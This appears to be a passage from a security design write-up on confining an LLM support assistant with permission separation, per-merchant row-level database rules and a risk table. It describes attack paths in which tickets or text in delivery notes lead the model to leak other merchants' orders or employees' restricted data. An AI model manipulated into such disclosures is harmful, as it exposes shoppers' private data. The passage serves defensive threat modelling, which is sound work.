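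Conflux treats permission to act and permission to see the answer as separate decisions. Suppose a merchant's owner and a warehouse worker share a chat with an agent, and the owner asks for the month's revenue. The owner may see the figure, but a reply in the chat would show it to the worker too. The application can send the reply to the owner privately, or limit replies in the chat to data that every participant may read. Older messages could also expose data to people who join later, so the application should either check each newcomer's right to read those messages or hide them.

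On a strict reading, Conflux would also block the support assistant's refunds. The shopper who wrote the ticket has no permission to issue refunds, and a reviewer's approval would not help, because Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat consent as an additional condition that gives nobody new authority. The company can avoid this by treating "request a refund" and "issue a refund" as different actions. Any shopper may request a refund through the assistant, and the reviewer, who has the authority, issues it.

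### Confining the support assistant to the ticket's merchant

The company now sets the merchant for each ticket when the ticket arrives. The server takes the merchant from the login if the sender is a merchant's employee, or from the shop whose form was used if the sender is a shopper. Tickets with no merchant go to a member of staff. Queries to the order database run under an account that can't bypass a row-level rule restricting them to that merchant's rows, and the model can no longer pass a merchant as an argument. The refund tool also takes the merchant from the session, so a single ticket can draw on only one merchant's refund cap.

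This limits what one ticket can expose, but anyone can use any shop's form, so an attacker could open a ticket with each of the 400 merchants and collect data from all of them. For tickets from shoppers, the database therefore also requires the order to belong to the email address that will receive the reply. An attacker who enters a victim's address can make the model read the victim's orders, but the reply goes to the victim.

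The second condition also ends the leak through standard emails, because the model has read only the recipient's own orders. The model no longer reads text that shoppers leave in other merchants' delivery notes.

| Orders the model can read | Worst path before an independent decision | People exposed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merchants' orders | A ticket leads the model to reveal other merchants' orders through its choice of standard emails | Shoppers at all 400 merchants | Critical |
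| Orders of the ticket's merchant | The same, but the attacker needs a ticket with each merchant | Shoppers at all 400 merchants | Critical |
| The merchant's orders for its employees, and their own orders for shoppers | An employee gets the assistant to reveal orders that the employee's role should not include | Shoppers at that employee's merchant | Serious |

Order data stays at serious because a merchant's own employees could still get data they aren't allowed to see. For example, the shop software hides shoppers' phone numbers from warehouse workers, but only in its website code. The database restricts access only by merchant, so a worker who opens a ticket could get the assistant to disclose the numbers. The company couldn't retrieve them afterwards, but the row-level rule limits the loss to one merchant's data. An outsider would have to steal an employee's login at each merchant to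 reach more. To lower the level further, the company would also have to enforce each merchant's staff roles in the database.
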